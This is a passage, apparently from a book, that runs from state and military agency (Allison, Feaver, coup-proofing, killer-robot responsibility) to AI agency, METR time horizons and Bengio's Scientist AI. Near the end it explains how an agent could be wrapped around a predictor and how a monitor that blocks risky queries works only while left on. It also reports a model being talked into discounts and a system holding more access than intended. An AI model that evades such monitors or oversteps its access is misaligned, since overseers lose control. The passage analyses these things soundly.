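Ten letters is a small sample for a single country. A post office that normally returns half of such letters would return three or fewer out of ten about one time in six by chance alone. Comparing income groups is therefore much safer than ranking neighbouring countries.

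The task is also unusually easy. It needs no new funding, costs no powerful person anything, and gives officials nobody to ask for a bribe. The experiment therefore measures whether low-level staff carry out a routine duty when nobody is watching. It is weak evidence of whether the same state could tax a landlord like Apion or empty a valley in two days. It also can't distinguish a post office that was unable to return a letter from one where somebody threw it away. Russia returned none of its ten letters while it was flying crews to the International Space Station. A state can evidently be very capable at one task and very bad at another, and a single score for its capacity would hide that difference.

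### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

The United States returned all ten letters, in an average of 16 days. Even a state this capable has to act through separate organisations, and its leaders may disagree. The political scientist Graham Allison examined how this affects US decisions in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which gives three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

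In Allison's first model, each state is a single actor that chooses the best means to its ends. The Soviet Union was behind the United States in missiles that could reach the other's territory, and putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way to narrow the gap. President Kennedy could have ignored the missiles, bombed them or invaded Cuba. He chose a naval blockade, which was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack, and left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether to escalate.

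This is the intentional stance applied to governments. It explains the main events well but some details poorly. For example, the Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secret and unloaded them at night, but its crews then built the launch sites in the open, where American spy planes photographed them.

The second model treats the state as a set of organisations following routines, much as March and Simon described firms. Soviet crews had never had to camouflage launch sites at home, so they didn't camouflage the ones they built in Cuba. Routines also shaped what the Americans knew and could do. Ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the successful flight, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over whose pilots should go. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a small, precise air strike on the missiles. The Air Force instead offered several hundred sorties,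 because it was working from an existing plan for war with Cuba that also included strikes on airfields and artillery. Even then, it wouldn't promise to destroy every missile.

In the third model, a decision results from bargaining between people with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence. Kennedy had publicly warned in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away, so doing nothing would have hurt his own political standing. The military chiefs wanted to attack. Kennedy chose the blockade partly because its supporters, who came to include his brother Robert and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, were the people he trusted most. With different people involved, the United States might have responded to the same missiles by bombing them.

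Allison's models address somewhat different questions, so they can be compatible. The first explains why the missiles went to Cuba, the second why they were so easy to find, and the third why officials chose one response over another. The models also suggest different remedies. If a state has chosen badly, better information may help. If its routines are at fault, it has to rewrite and rehearse them long before a crisis. If the bargaining is at fault, it matters more who takes part.

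All of this is consistent with the United States having been an agent. A group agent's decisions have to come from somewhere inside it, and arguments between advisers are one source.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison made the president look too weak. He argued that presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to listen to, and that blaming the bureaucracy lets them escape responsibility. White House recordings released years later support Krasner. On 27 October 1962 Kennedy favoured trading American missiles in Turkey for the ones in Cuba, although most of his advisers argued against it, and that evening Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. The president could overrule his advisers, but he could not get a small air strike that was sure to work, because the Air Force was unable to provide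 one.

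## Limits on what militaries can do

The US Air Force, which couldn't offer Kennedy a small air strike, was part of the American state but had its own commanders, plans and routines. Governments rely on such organisations whenever they use force. What governments can achieve depends on whether these organisations share their aims, and on what happens to orders on the way to the front.

### An agent within an agent

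Kendy Hess, who argues that companies can have free will, suggests that branches of the armed forces can be agents too. Their chains of command and regulations give them the kind of internal decision structure that French looked for in corporations. The alternative is to treat an army as part of the state, as a hand is part of a person, so that the state is the only agent when the army acts.

An army could be both part of a state and an agent in its own right, because part of one agent may have its own beliefs and goals. The useful test is whether attributing beliefs and goals to the army helps to predict what it does. If the engineers' headquarters wants whatever the ministry wants, counting it as a second agent doesn't improve an observer's predictions. But suppose ministers ask every year for units that can build levees, and headquarters, under one general after another, spends the money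 on combat bridges. An observer who knows only the government's aims will keep making wrong predictions about the army.

A coup may show only the aims of a faction, though it seems to be the plainest evidence that an army has its own aims. In Greece in 1967, a group of colonels seized power before some of the generals could carry out their own planned coup. An army that acts as a separate agent when it buys equipment can still be a collection of rivals when it enters politics.

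### Civilian control as supervision

In *Armed servants*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2003) treats civilian leaders as a principal and the military as their agent, just as economists treat a firm's owners and managers. On this account, whether officers obey depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience.

Feaver calls disobedience "shirking", even when it involves hard work. A general shirks if he works long hours to slow down a withdrawal he opposes, or tells ministers that an intervention he dislikes would take twice as many troops as it really would. Civilians can find this out only by monitoring him. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that they are likely to monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome.

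Suppose the general values delaying the withdrawal at 10 points and would lose 50 if dismissed. (These numbers are not Feaver's.) If civilians notice half of all delays and dismiss half the generals they catch, his expected loss is 12.5 points, so he complies. If the war moves somewhere harder to observe and they notice only a quarter of delays, his expected loss falls to 6.25 points and he delays.

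The threat of punishment also has to be believable. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him despite a public outcry. Colin Powell helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly but kept his post.

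Feaver assumes that the military has preferences of its own, so the successes of his account are some evidence that the military is an agent. The account works best for deliberate resistance. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observe that most American generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. Some of what looks like calculated shirking may therefore be habit, and in that case a government that monitored the military more closely would be addressing the wrong problem.

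### Why willing armies still fail

An army that wants to obey can still fail to do what its government ordered. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz explained why in *On War* (1832) with the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before nightfall, which should take four or five hours on a good road. But the next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road is bad, and the traveller is glad to find any lodging. Clausewitz called the combined effect of such small difficulties friction, and thought it was the main difference between real war and war on paper.

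Armies suffer from friction partly because a battalion consists of many people, any one of whom can hold it up. Fog may hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the commander, and rain may make a battalion arrive hours late. Commanders also act on poor information. Clausewitz thought much of the intelligence in war is contradictory and even more of it is false. Waiting for confirmation reduces that uncertainty but adds delay.

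Planning causes delay too. American officers learn to spend no more than a third of the available time on their own plans and leave the rest to their subordinates. Suppose a division has 48 hours before an attack. If the division, brigade, battalion and company each use a third of the time they receive, the platoons have about nine and a half hours to prepare. If each level uses half, the platoons have three hours. Staffs can avoid some of this delay by planning in parallel, but then they have to start before they know exactly what their superiors want.

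### Fixing the purpose and leaving the means

The Prussian army responded by giving subordinates more freedom, an approach many Western armies now teach as mission command. A commander says what the subordinate must achieve and why, and the subordinate decides how. In the flood, a commander might order the engineers to build a levee by Thursday so that the hospital stays dry. If the sandbags don't arrive, they can use rubble without asking anyone. If the river breaks through upstream and makes the levee useless, they can start moving patients, because they know what the levee was for.

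The stated purpose also helps the engineers decide which calls for help to refuse. But engineers who are free to use rubble are also free to wander off, and the method relies on their judgement not to. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian general attacked French troops on high ground on his own initiative because he took them for a rearguard. They were a whole corps, and the Prussian high command had not wanted a battle there. Other Prussian units then marched towards the sound of the guns without waiting for orders, rescued the attack and won the battle, while French forces nearby gave their own side little help.

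Mission command can be read as a way to achieve what Millgram calls determination, the ability to keep to a course of action despite disturbances, though he doesn't discuss it in those terms. Missing sandbags resemble the wind and traffic in his example of crossing a car park, and a breach upstream is a defeater because it removes the reason for building the levee. Telling subordinates the purpose of their orders lets them deal with both. The comparison is imperfect because friction also includes shortages that persistence can't overcome. Millgram's missions are also looser than military ones, which usually come with a purpose that subordinates may not change.

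The technique works only under certain conditions, as Millgram would expect. Officers need common training so that they can predict what their neighbours will do, and commanders must be willing to trust them with decisions. A ruler who fears his own army can't safely trust its officers in this way.

### Armies that threaten their own rulers

An army that can coordinate large attacks on a foreign enemy can also coordinate an attack on the presidential palace. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that regimes worried about coups therefore organise their forces differently from regimes worried mainly about conventional war.

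| | Organised for conventional war | Organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By competence | By political loyalty |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, including large exercises | Limited, especially for large units together |
| Command | Clear, with decisions left to lower levels | Centralised, often with rival chains of command |
| Information | Units share it | Units report upwards and don't talk to each other |

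Almost every line in the right-hand column is incompatible with mission command. An army that fits this column might still defend a trench, but it should struggle with operations that combine infantry, armour and artillery.

Talmadge tests this by comparing pairs of countries at war. North and South Vietnam shared a culture and a history, and the South had American equipment and advisers. The communist party in the North had little to fear from its army and trained it hard. In the South, President Ngo Dinh Diem had survived a coup attempt in 1960 and promoted officers for their loyalty. At Ap Bac in January 1963, his troops outnumbered the guerrillas by roughly four to one and had helicopters, artillery and armoured carriers. The carriers' commander waited hours before going to help stranded infantry, and the guerrillas escaped overnight.

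During the Iran-Iraq War, which began in 1980, both regimes feared their officers. Iran's new rulers had purged the Shah's army and built up the Revolutionary Guards as a counterweight. Saddam Hussein kept Iraqi commanders under tight control, and his forces needed about a month to take the lightly defended city of Khorramshahr. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam gave commanders more freedom and let them rehearse large operations. Iraqi forces retook the peninsula in less than two days in April 1988.

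The change within Iraq is the most persuasive evidence, because the country's ruler, culture and enemy stayed the same. It doesn't isolate the cause completely, because by 1988 Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using chemical weapons and receiving US intelligence. Talmadge also finds that in South Vietnam, one division stationed far from the capital fought much better than most.

Rulers like Diem coup-proof their armies, deliberately keeping them less capable than they could be. This may be a sensible choice, since Diem's own officers overthrew and killed him ten months after Ap Bac. The flood government, by contrast, was limited by a lack of officials and buses.

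### Who answers for an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons seem to offer rulers and commanders a force with no preferences of its own, but they make it harder to say who is responsible for what it does. In *Killer robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if such a weapon committed an atrocity. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* recounts his scenario, in which an AI-directed aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow argued that it might be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, who neither intended nor could predict the attack, and that nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

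In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Isaac Taylor (2021) accepts that individuals are sometimes, but not always, responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. When no individual is responsible, he argues, we may be able to hold group agents in the military-industrial complex responsible, or the complex as a whole. This would close the responsibility gap, or at least make it less harmful, and so remove one objection to using the weapons.

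An arms manufacturer or an air force is plausibly a group agent. The military-industrial complex as a whole is much less plausibly one, because its ministries, contractors and armed services have no common procedure for making decisions. List and Pettit suggest that we may sometimes hold a group responsible before it is fully an agent, to make it become one, as parents do with children. According to a reader's notes titled *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots*, Taylor accepts this idea only where blame would push the group towards agency. That condition is hard to meet for a loose network of competitors, because blaming the network gives no particular member a reason to change. By contrast, an air force blamed for failing to test a weapon might test the next one differently.

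Taylor later became more sceptical. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Taylor concludes that appeals to collective responsibility are of limited use, because some models of it don't fit the use of AI and others fit but leave most of the problems the gap causes. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) replied to this paper by questioning whether the gap exists. Wood argues that in almost all military cases, one or more people obviously decided to deploy the weapon and are responsible for what follows, so group responsibility is seldom needed.

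Several philosophers support Wood's side. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes a military robot as one partner in a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that collective responsibility is simply the joint responsibility of human beings. In his example, a soldier reports a man planting a bomb, a drone crew studies the images, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They share responsibility for the killing because they act together. If the weapon is autonomous and unpredictable, the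 officials who knew or should have known this are responsible for deploying it.

This explains whom to blame better than it explains what to blame them for. The commander who sent out Sparrow's aircraft is responsible for taking a risk with it, but did not decide to kill men who were surrendering. If tests had shown that the aircraft often ignored surrenders, the commander is nearly as guilty as if they had ordered the attack. If thousands of tests had shown no such problem, Wood can still name the commander, but the commander seems to deserve much less blame than the atrocity would normally call for, so Taylor's original problem remains in such cases.

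*A Moral Bind?* also argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how militaries assign responsibility in practice, where commanders all along the chain of command often have incentives not to assign it. A commander who investigates a subordinate may expose their own mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody, even though people had chosen the target and there was therefore no gap of the kind Sparrow describes. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology.

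### AI in decisions to use force

Most military AI in use advises people, who then make the decisions. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) examines how AI might contribute to starting wars. If a state automated its defences, a machine's response to a cyberattack, for instance, could start a conflict. More often, an AI system would predict an adversary's moves or recommend a course of action, and leaders would decide.

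Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake fluent output for considered judgement. People already tend to accept what computers tell them, and this illusion would make them more deferential. Leaders who also come to see the system as an agent that can bear responsibility may believe that they are "off the moral hook" themselves. Erskine and Miller deny that language models can deliberate or reflect at all. That claim is open to dispute, but their warning doesn't depend on it. Even if an AI system reasoned well about whether to go to war, a government that followed its advice would still be responsible for going to war.

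In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how readily people defer to such advice. They recruited 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice could be right or wrong.

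Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They changed them nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This information barely affected the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help. But the cadets also got 77% of their practice identifications right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice, so some of the difference may come from skill at the task. The cadets were also taking a short survey, with no lives at stake.

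Distrusting a system can be as dangerous as deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They also cite Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people make more errors of over-reliance when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Making an AI adviser more accurate could therefore reduce its errors but make people less likely to catch those that remain.

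The United States used such a system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, extensively in its 2026 war with Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that in earlier use it let about twenty people match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This greatly reduces one source of delay, but it may leave fewer people who could notice that something is wrong.

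On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays American reporting that Pentagon investigators found the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

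Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. Each could therefore assume that checking was someone else's job. This kind of organisational failure is old, and a disconnected database could also have misled a staff of two thousand working without Maven. But Maven may have given people a reason to stop checking.

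The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That would satisfy Wood's requirement that somebody be responsible, but it wouldn't show that the person had a real chance to discover the mistake. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon in July to release the findings of its inquiry into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't published them in late October.

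One strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. More strikes or looser rules for approving them could also explain the increase, so it doesn't show that AI caused the harm. It does count against the claim that faster analysis alone protects civilians. Commanders can choose to use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

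## Limits on what AI systems can do

Maven helps people choose targets, but people carry out the strikes. Many newer AI systems work with far less supervision. Someone gives such a system a task, and it writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Describing how much agency a system has makes it easier to examine what limits it. Recent accounts mostly use several scales, because a system can be high on one and low on another.

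### Several scales instead of one

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions. Goal-directedness is a tendency to seek certain states in many situations and to keep them despite disturbances. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without anyone's intervention and, at a higher level, to learn instead of relying on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else carrying out the action. Planning concerns how far ahead the system can work out what to do. Intentionality, the most demanding, is acting for reasons. Dung thinks that having beliefs and being able to examine and revise one's reasons would be enough for intentionality.

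People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, score high on four of Dung's dimensions of agency but very low on efficacy. A single scale would not capture this difference.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5, and is intended for regulators. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Joyce Chai and Peter Railton list seven capacities, the last of which is exercising the other six without outside control. They count even a sponge larva, which can't plan, as a modest agent because it can swim towards light and find a place to settle.

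| | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness |
| Independence | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Effect on the world | Efficacy | Efficacy | – |
| Looking ahead | Planning | Part of goal complexity | Planning and self-monitoring |
| Range of tasks | – | Generality | – |
| Inner workings | Intentionality | – | Representation, expectation, decision-making, learning |

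The same word can mean different things in different columns. A factory robot that runs all night on a fixed program has a lot of autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, because nobody needs to supervise it, but little in Dung's, because its designer decided everything it does.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels are the easiest to apply. The first three rows below show their own scores. The last row is an estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, in a hypothetical job maintaining a company's software. In that job, it can edit and test the code, but a person has to approve each release.

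| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 maintaining software | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Fable gets 3 for autonomy because a person makes one critical decision, and 4 for goal complexity because a large repair involves many interdependent steps. It gets 4 for generality because it can handle most kinds of mental work, though this is a matter of judgement. Efficacy is the hardest to score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated ones, physical ones, and ones where people carry out the system's suggestions. Deleting a customer database doesn't fit any of these, because the records are real, the deletion doesn't involve moving physical objects, and no person carries it out.

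If the company stopped requiring approval, Fable's autonomy score would rise to 4. If it also let Fable run its machine tools, the efficacy score would rise to 4 as well. The model would be the same, so the scores describe a model in a particular job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept this and recommend reassessing systems whenever their deployment changes.

### Doubts about whether AI systems are agents

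These accounts all assume that AI systems can have some agency, but Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models have any. They set three conditions for agency, drawn from the study of living things. An agent must sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. Some things must be good for it and others bad, because it could break down. It must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings by those standards, so that it is the source of its actions.

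A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because sugar feeds that metabolism, and the bacterium does the swimming. A hospital patient is also a living individual with needs, but doesn't meet the third condition when a nurse looks after those needs, because the nurse is the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails all their conditions for agency. People keep it running, nothing threatens it if it answers badly, and it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They acknowledge that memory, planning and tools bring a model closer to meeting the third condition, because its own earlier output helps determine what it does next.

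That concession matters more now that some systems work for hours on one prompt. But better performance doesn't help a model meet the first two conditions, since it can prove a theorem without doing anything to maintain itself. Whether that rules the model out as an agent depends on why one is asking. List's conditions are enough to predict what a system will do and where it will fail. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves say that language models easily count as agents on the view that minds are information processors. Their own conditions bear more on whether failure matters to the system, and Millgram's argument about Zelig also depends on that.

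The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a position in between, which he calls "agency without intelligence". As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise it, an agent needs only to be able to act and to be independent of outside control. They think this definition is too broad, because not every output of a system is a purposeful action.

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca objects to Floridi and Sanders's earlier account, which counts a technology as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can operate without outside direction, and adapts by learning. An octopus's tentacle seems to meet all three criteria. The tentacles contain three-fifths of the animal's nervous system, a tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends when the octopus fetches food, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. But a tentacle's movements make sense only as part of what the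 octopus is doing. Figà-Talamanca concludes that an AI system is likewise a "scaffold", a responsive piece of the environment that an agent uses.

This is a good objection to the three criteria, but it doesn't show that AI systems resemble tentacles. An army is part of a state and may still be an agent, if attributing goals to it improves an observer's predictions. Predicting what a tentacle will fetch requires knowing what the octopus wants. But an observer who knows that a coding system is working overnight on a fault can predict a good deal of what it will do without knowing who assigned the task.

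Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another when they hold each other accountable. They therefore reject the search for inner properties that make a system an agent, and think it makes no sense to call a model "increasingly agentic". They ask whether anyone would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one back. They also warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by presenting what its product did as the product's own act.

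The warning is sound, but it doesn't depend on the theory. Employers are often liable for what their employees do, even though the employees are plainly agents. The theory also leaves out facts that stay the same no matter who is attributing agency. For example, two people who disagree about whether Fable is an agent can still agree that it isn't allowed to release code.

### Ability, access and disposition

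That missing permission is a limit of access. Other limits concern a system's ability or its disposition, and the three differ in what would remove them. Better training or more computing power can remove a limit of ability, while a password, a budget or a signature can remove a limit of access. A limit of disposition comes from what the system tends to do with the abilities and access it has.

Suppose the AI system in the flood has to hire fifty buses. It may know which company has them and what to write, but it still needs a way to send the message, authority to spend, money in an account, and a person or firm that the contract can bind. Timaite and Castelle expect that AI systems won't get legal personhood in the near future, so someone else will have to be the party to the contract. A more capable model would still need all four to be provided. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment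 as one measure of how much a system can change in its environment, and this measure would rise as people provided them.

People sometimes give an AI system access before anyone has checked what it can do or is disposed to do. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) describes experts watching in horror as ordinary users give unvalidated systems control of passwords and credit cards. Anthropic's incident reports from 2026 also show that a system may have more access than intended.

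Disposition matters most in ongoing jobs, such as running a business. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to the company's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the model could find suppliers for unusual requests, but staff talked it into discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were staff who qualified for the discount, the model understood the argument and announced that it would end discount codes. It had full control over its prices, but within days it was offering the codes again.

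In a second phase later that year, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better records, and made them check costs before quoting a price. Weeks with losses became rare. Because these changes were made together, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Both phases used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what a current system would earn.

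Testers often can't tell from a single failure which limit caused it. If a system stops after an hour and reports that it has finished, it may have been unable to continue, or it may tend to stop early. Testers can rephrase the instructions and try again. If the system then succeeds, it already had the ability, but if it fails again, they still can't tell which limit was the cause.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

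The best-known measure of AI agents' ability is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work in human time, and the model may finish much faster.

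METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. It reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

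The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length, which ignores failed attempts and differences between people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 14.5-hour horizon could be as short as about 6 hours or as long as about 33. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the growth rate.

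Models are still weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR tested models on some tasks of this kind. The models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same pattern in other measures, as the three that show progress speeding up all concentrate on programming and mathematics.

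### From half the time to nearly always

A company that hands over its payroll needs more than a 50% chance of success. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one level of reliability into another. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

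$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H},$$

where $H$ is the 50% horizon. Every additional $H$ halves the chance of success, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life. The chances multiply here as they did for the agent that had to absorb 20 interruptions in a row.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that a model can complete with probability $P$:

$$t = H \log_2 \frac{1}{P}.$$

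Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. At 90% reliability, its horizon shrinks to $27 \times \log_2(1/0.9) \approx 27 \times 0.152 \approx 4.1$ hours. At 99% reliability, it shrinks to about 23 minutes.

The assumption can be tested against METR's estimates at 80% reliability. For GPT-3.5, released in 2022, the 50% horizon was 36 seconds. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 12 seconds, close to METR's estimate of 10. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula's prediction is much higher than METR's estimate.

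| Reliability | 27-hour horizon, Ord's formula | Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's formula | Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 14.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.7 hours | 1.05 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.2 hours | (14 minutes) |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 13 minutes | (9 seconds) |

The figures in brackets are extrapolations from METR's estimates at 50% and 80%, not METR's own figures. They come from a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the kind METR fits to its data, drawn through those two estimates. The nine-second figure is too far from the measurements to take literally, but the direction is clear. If a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% followed the same pattern as Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about two hours. The figures of 4.1 hours and 23 minutes from Ord's formula are therefore probably too optimistic.

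Part of the reason is that length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. If a model can't read a certain kind of chart, it will fail a five-minute task that depends on one. A model that fails 15% of tasks for reasons like this can't reach 90% reliability at any length. Errors in METR's human times may also contribute. If a task labelled as one hour really takes five, a failure on it is recorded as a failure on a one-hour task, which makes the 80% horizon seem shorter than it is.

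Everyday work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on work inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. A large gap is plausible because real work is messier than a test. Some of the gap may reflect how staff use the systems, since those who hand over work in small pieces produce little evidence about long tasks.

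### Restricting agency on purpose

Most developers are trying to remove these limits, but some researchers want to keep or add them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of AI agents more capable than themselves. According to the paper, this danger requires intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways of acting on the world. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control, so a designer could keep a system's intelligence and limit its goals and affordances.

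Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. One part generates possible explanations of the data and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. The other answers questions with probabilities averaged over those explanations. The system can only output probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a levee will hold.

The design restricts the system's means because every question has one correct probability, given the explanations and their weights, and a system that gives that answer can't choose a different one for its effect. The design removes goals by training the system only to fit the evidence. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts items into categories. The program has no preferences if it is trained only to match the data, but it does have them if its designers make one category count double.

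A prediction can still change what happens. If the system announces that the town will probably evacuate, people may start packing. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. This removes a way of manipulating people but makes some answers less useful, since the mayor may want to know what will happen after the announcement.

A more serious difficulty is that someone could build an agent around the system, using a simple program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent with a certain goal would do next and then does it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer and block any whose estimated risk is too high. The check works only if the operator leaves it on. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures won't be enough without laws and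 treaties. The design is also largely untested. A trained network only approximates the correct probabilities, and researchers have so far tried the underlying methods on much smaller problems.

Designers could instead keep the goals and narrow everything else. A system that knows only how to drive and can control only a car is still an agent, but it can do little besides drive. Bengio and colleagues also mention limiting how far ahead a system can plan. This would make dangerous schemes harder to carry out, but it would also rule out many of the day-long software jobs that the newest models can complete.

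## Groups made up of AI agents

Several AI agents may be able to finish a job that is too long for one by dividing it. Such teams also help to test why firms, governments and armies lose information and slow down as they grow. The cause could be size itself, or it could be that their members are people, who get tired, protect their careers and want different things. AI agents have no careers, and a team can consist of copies of one model with the same instructions. If such a team has the same trouble as a firm, conflicting interests probably aren't the cause. The comparison is imperfect because language models learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits from it.

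### How a team divides and combines its work

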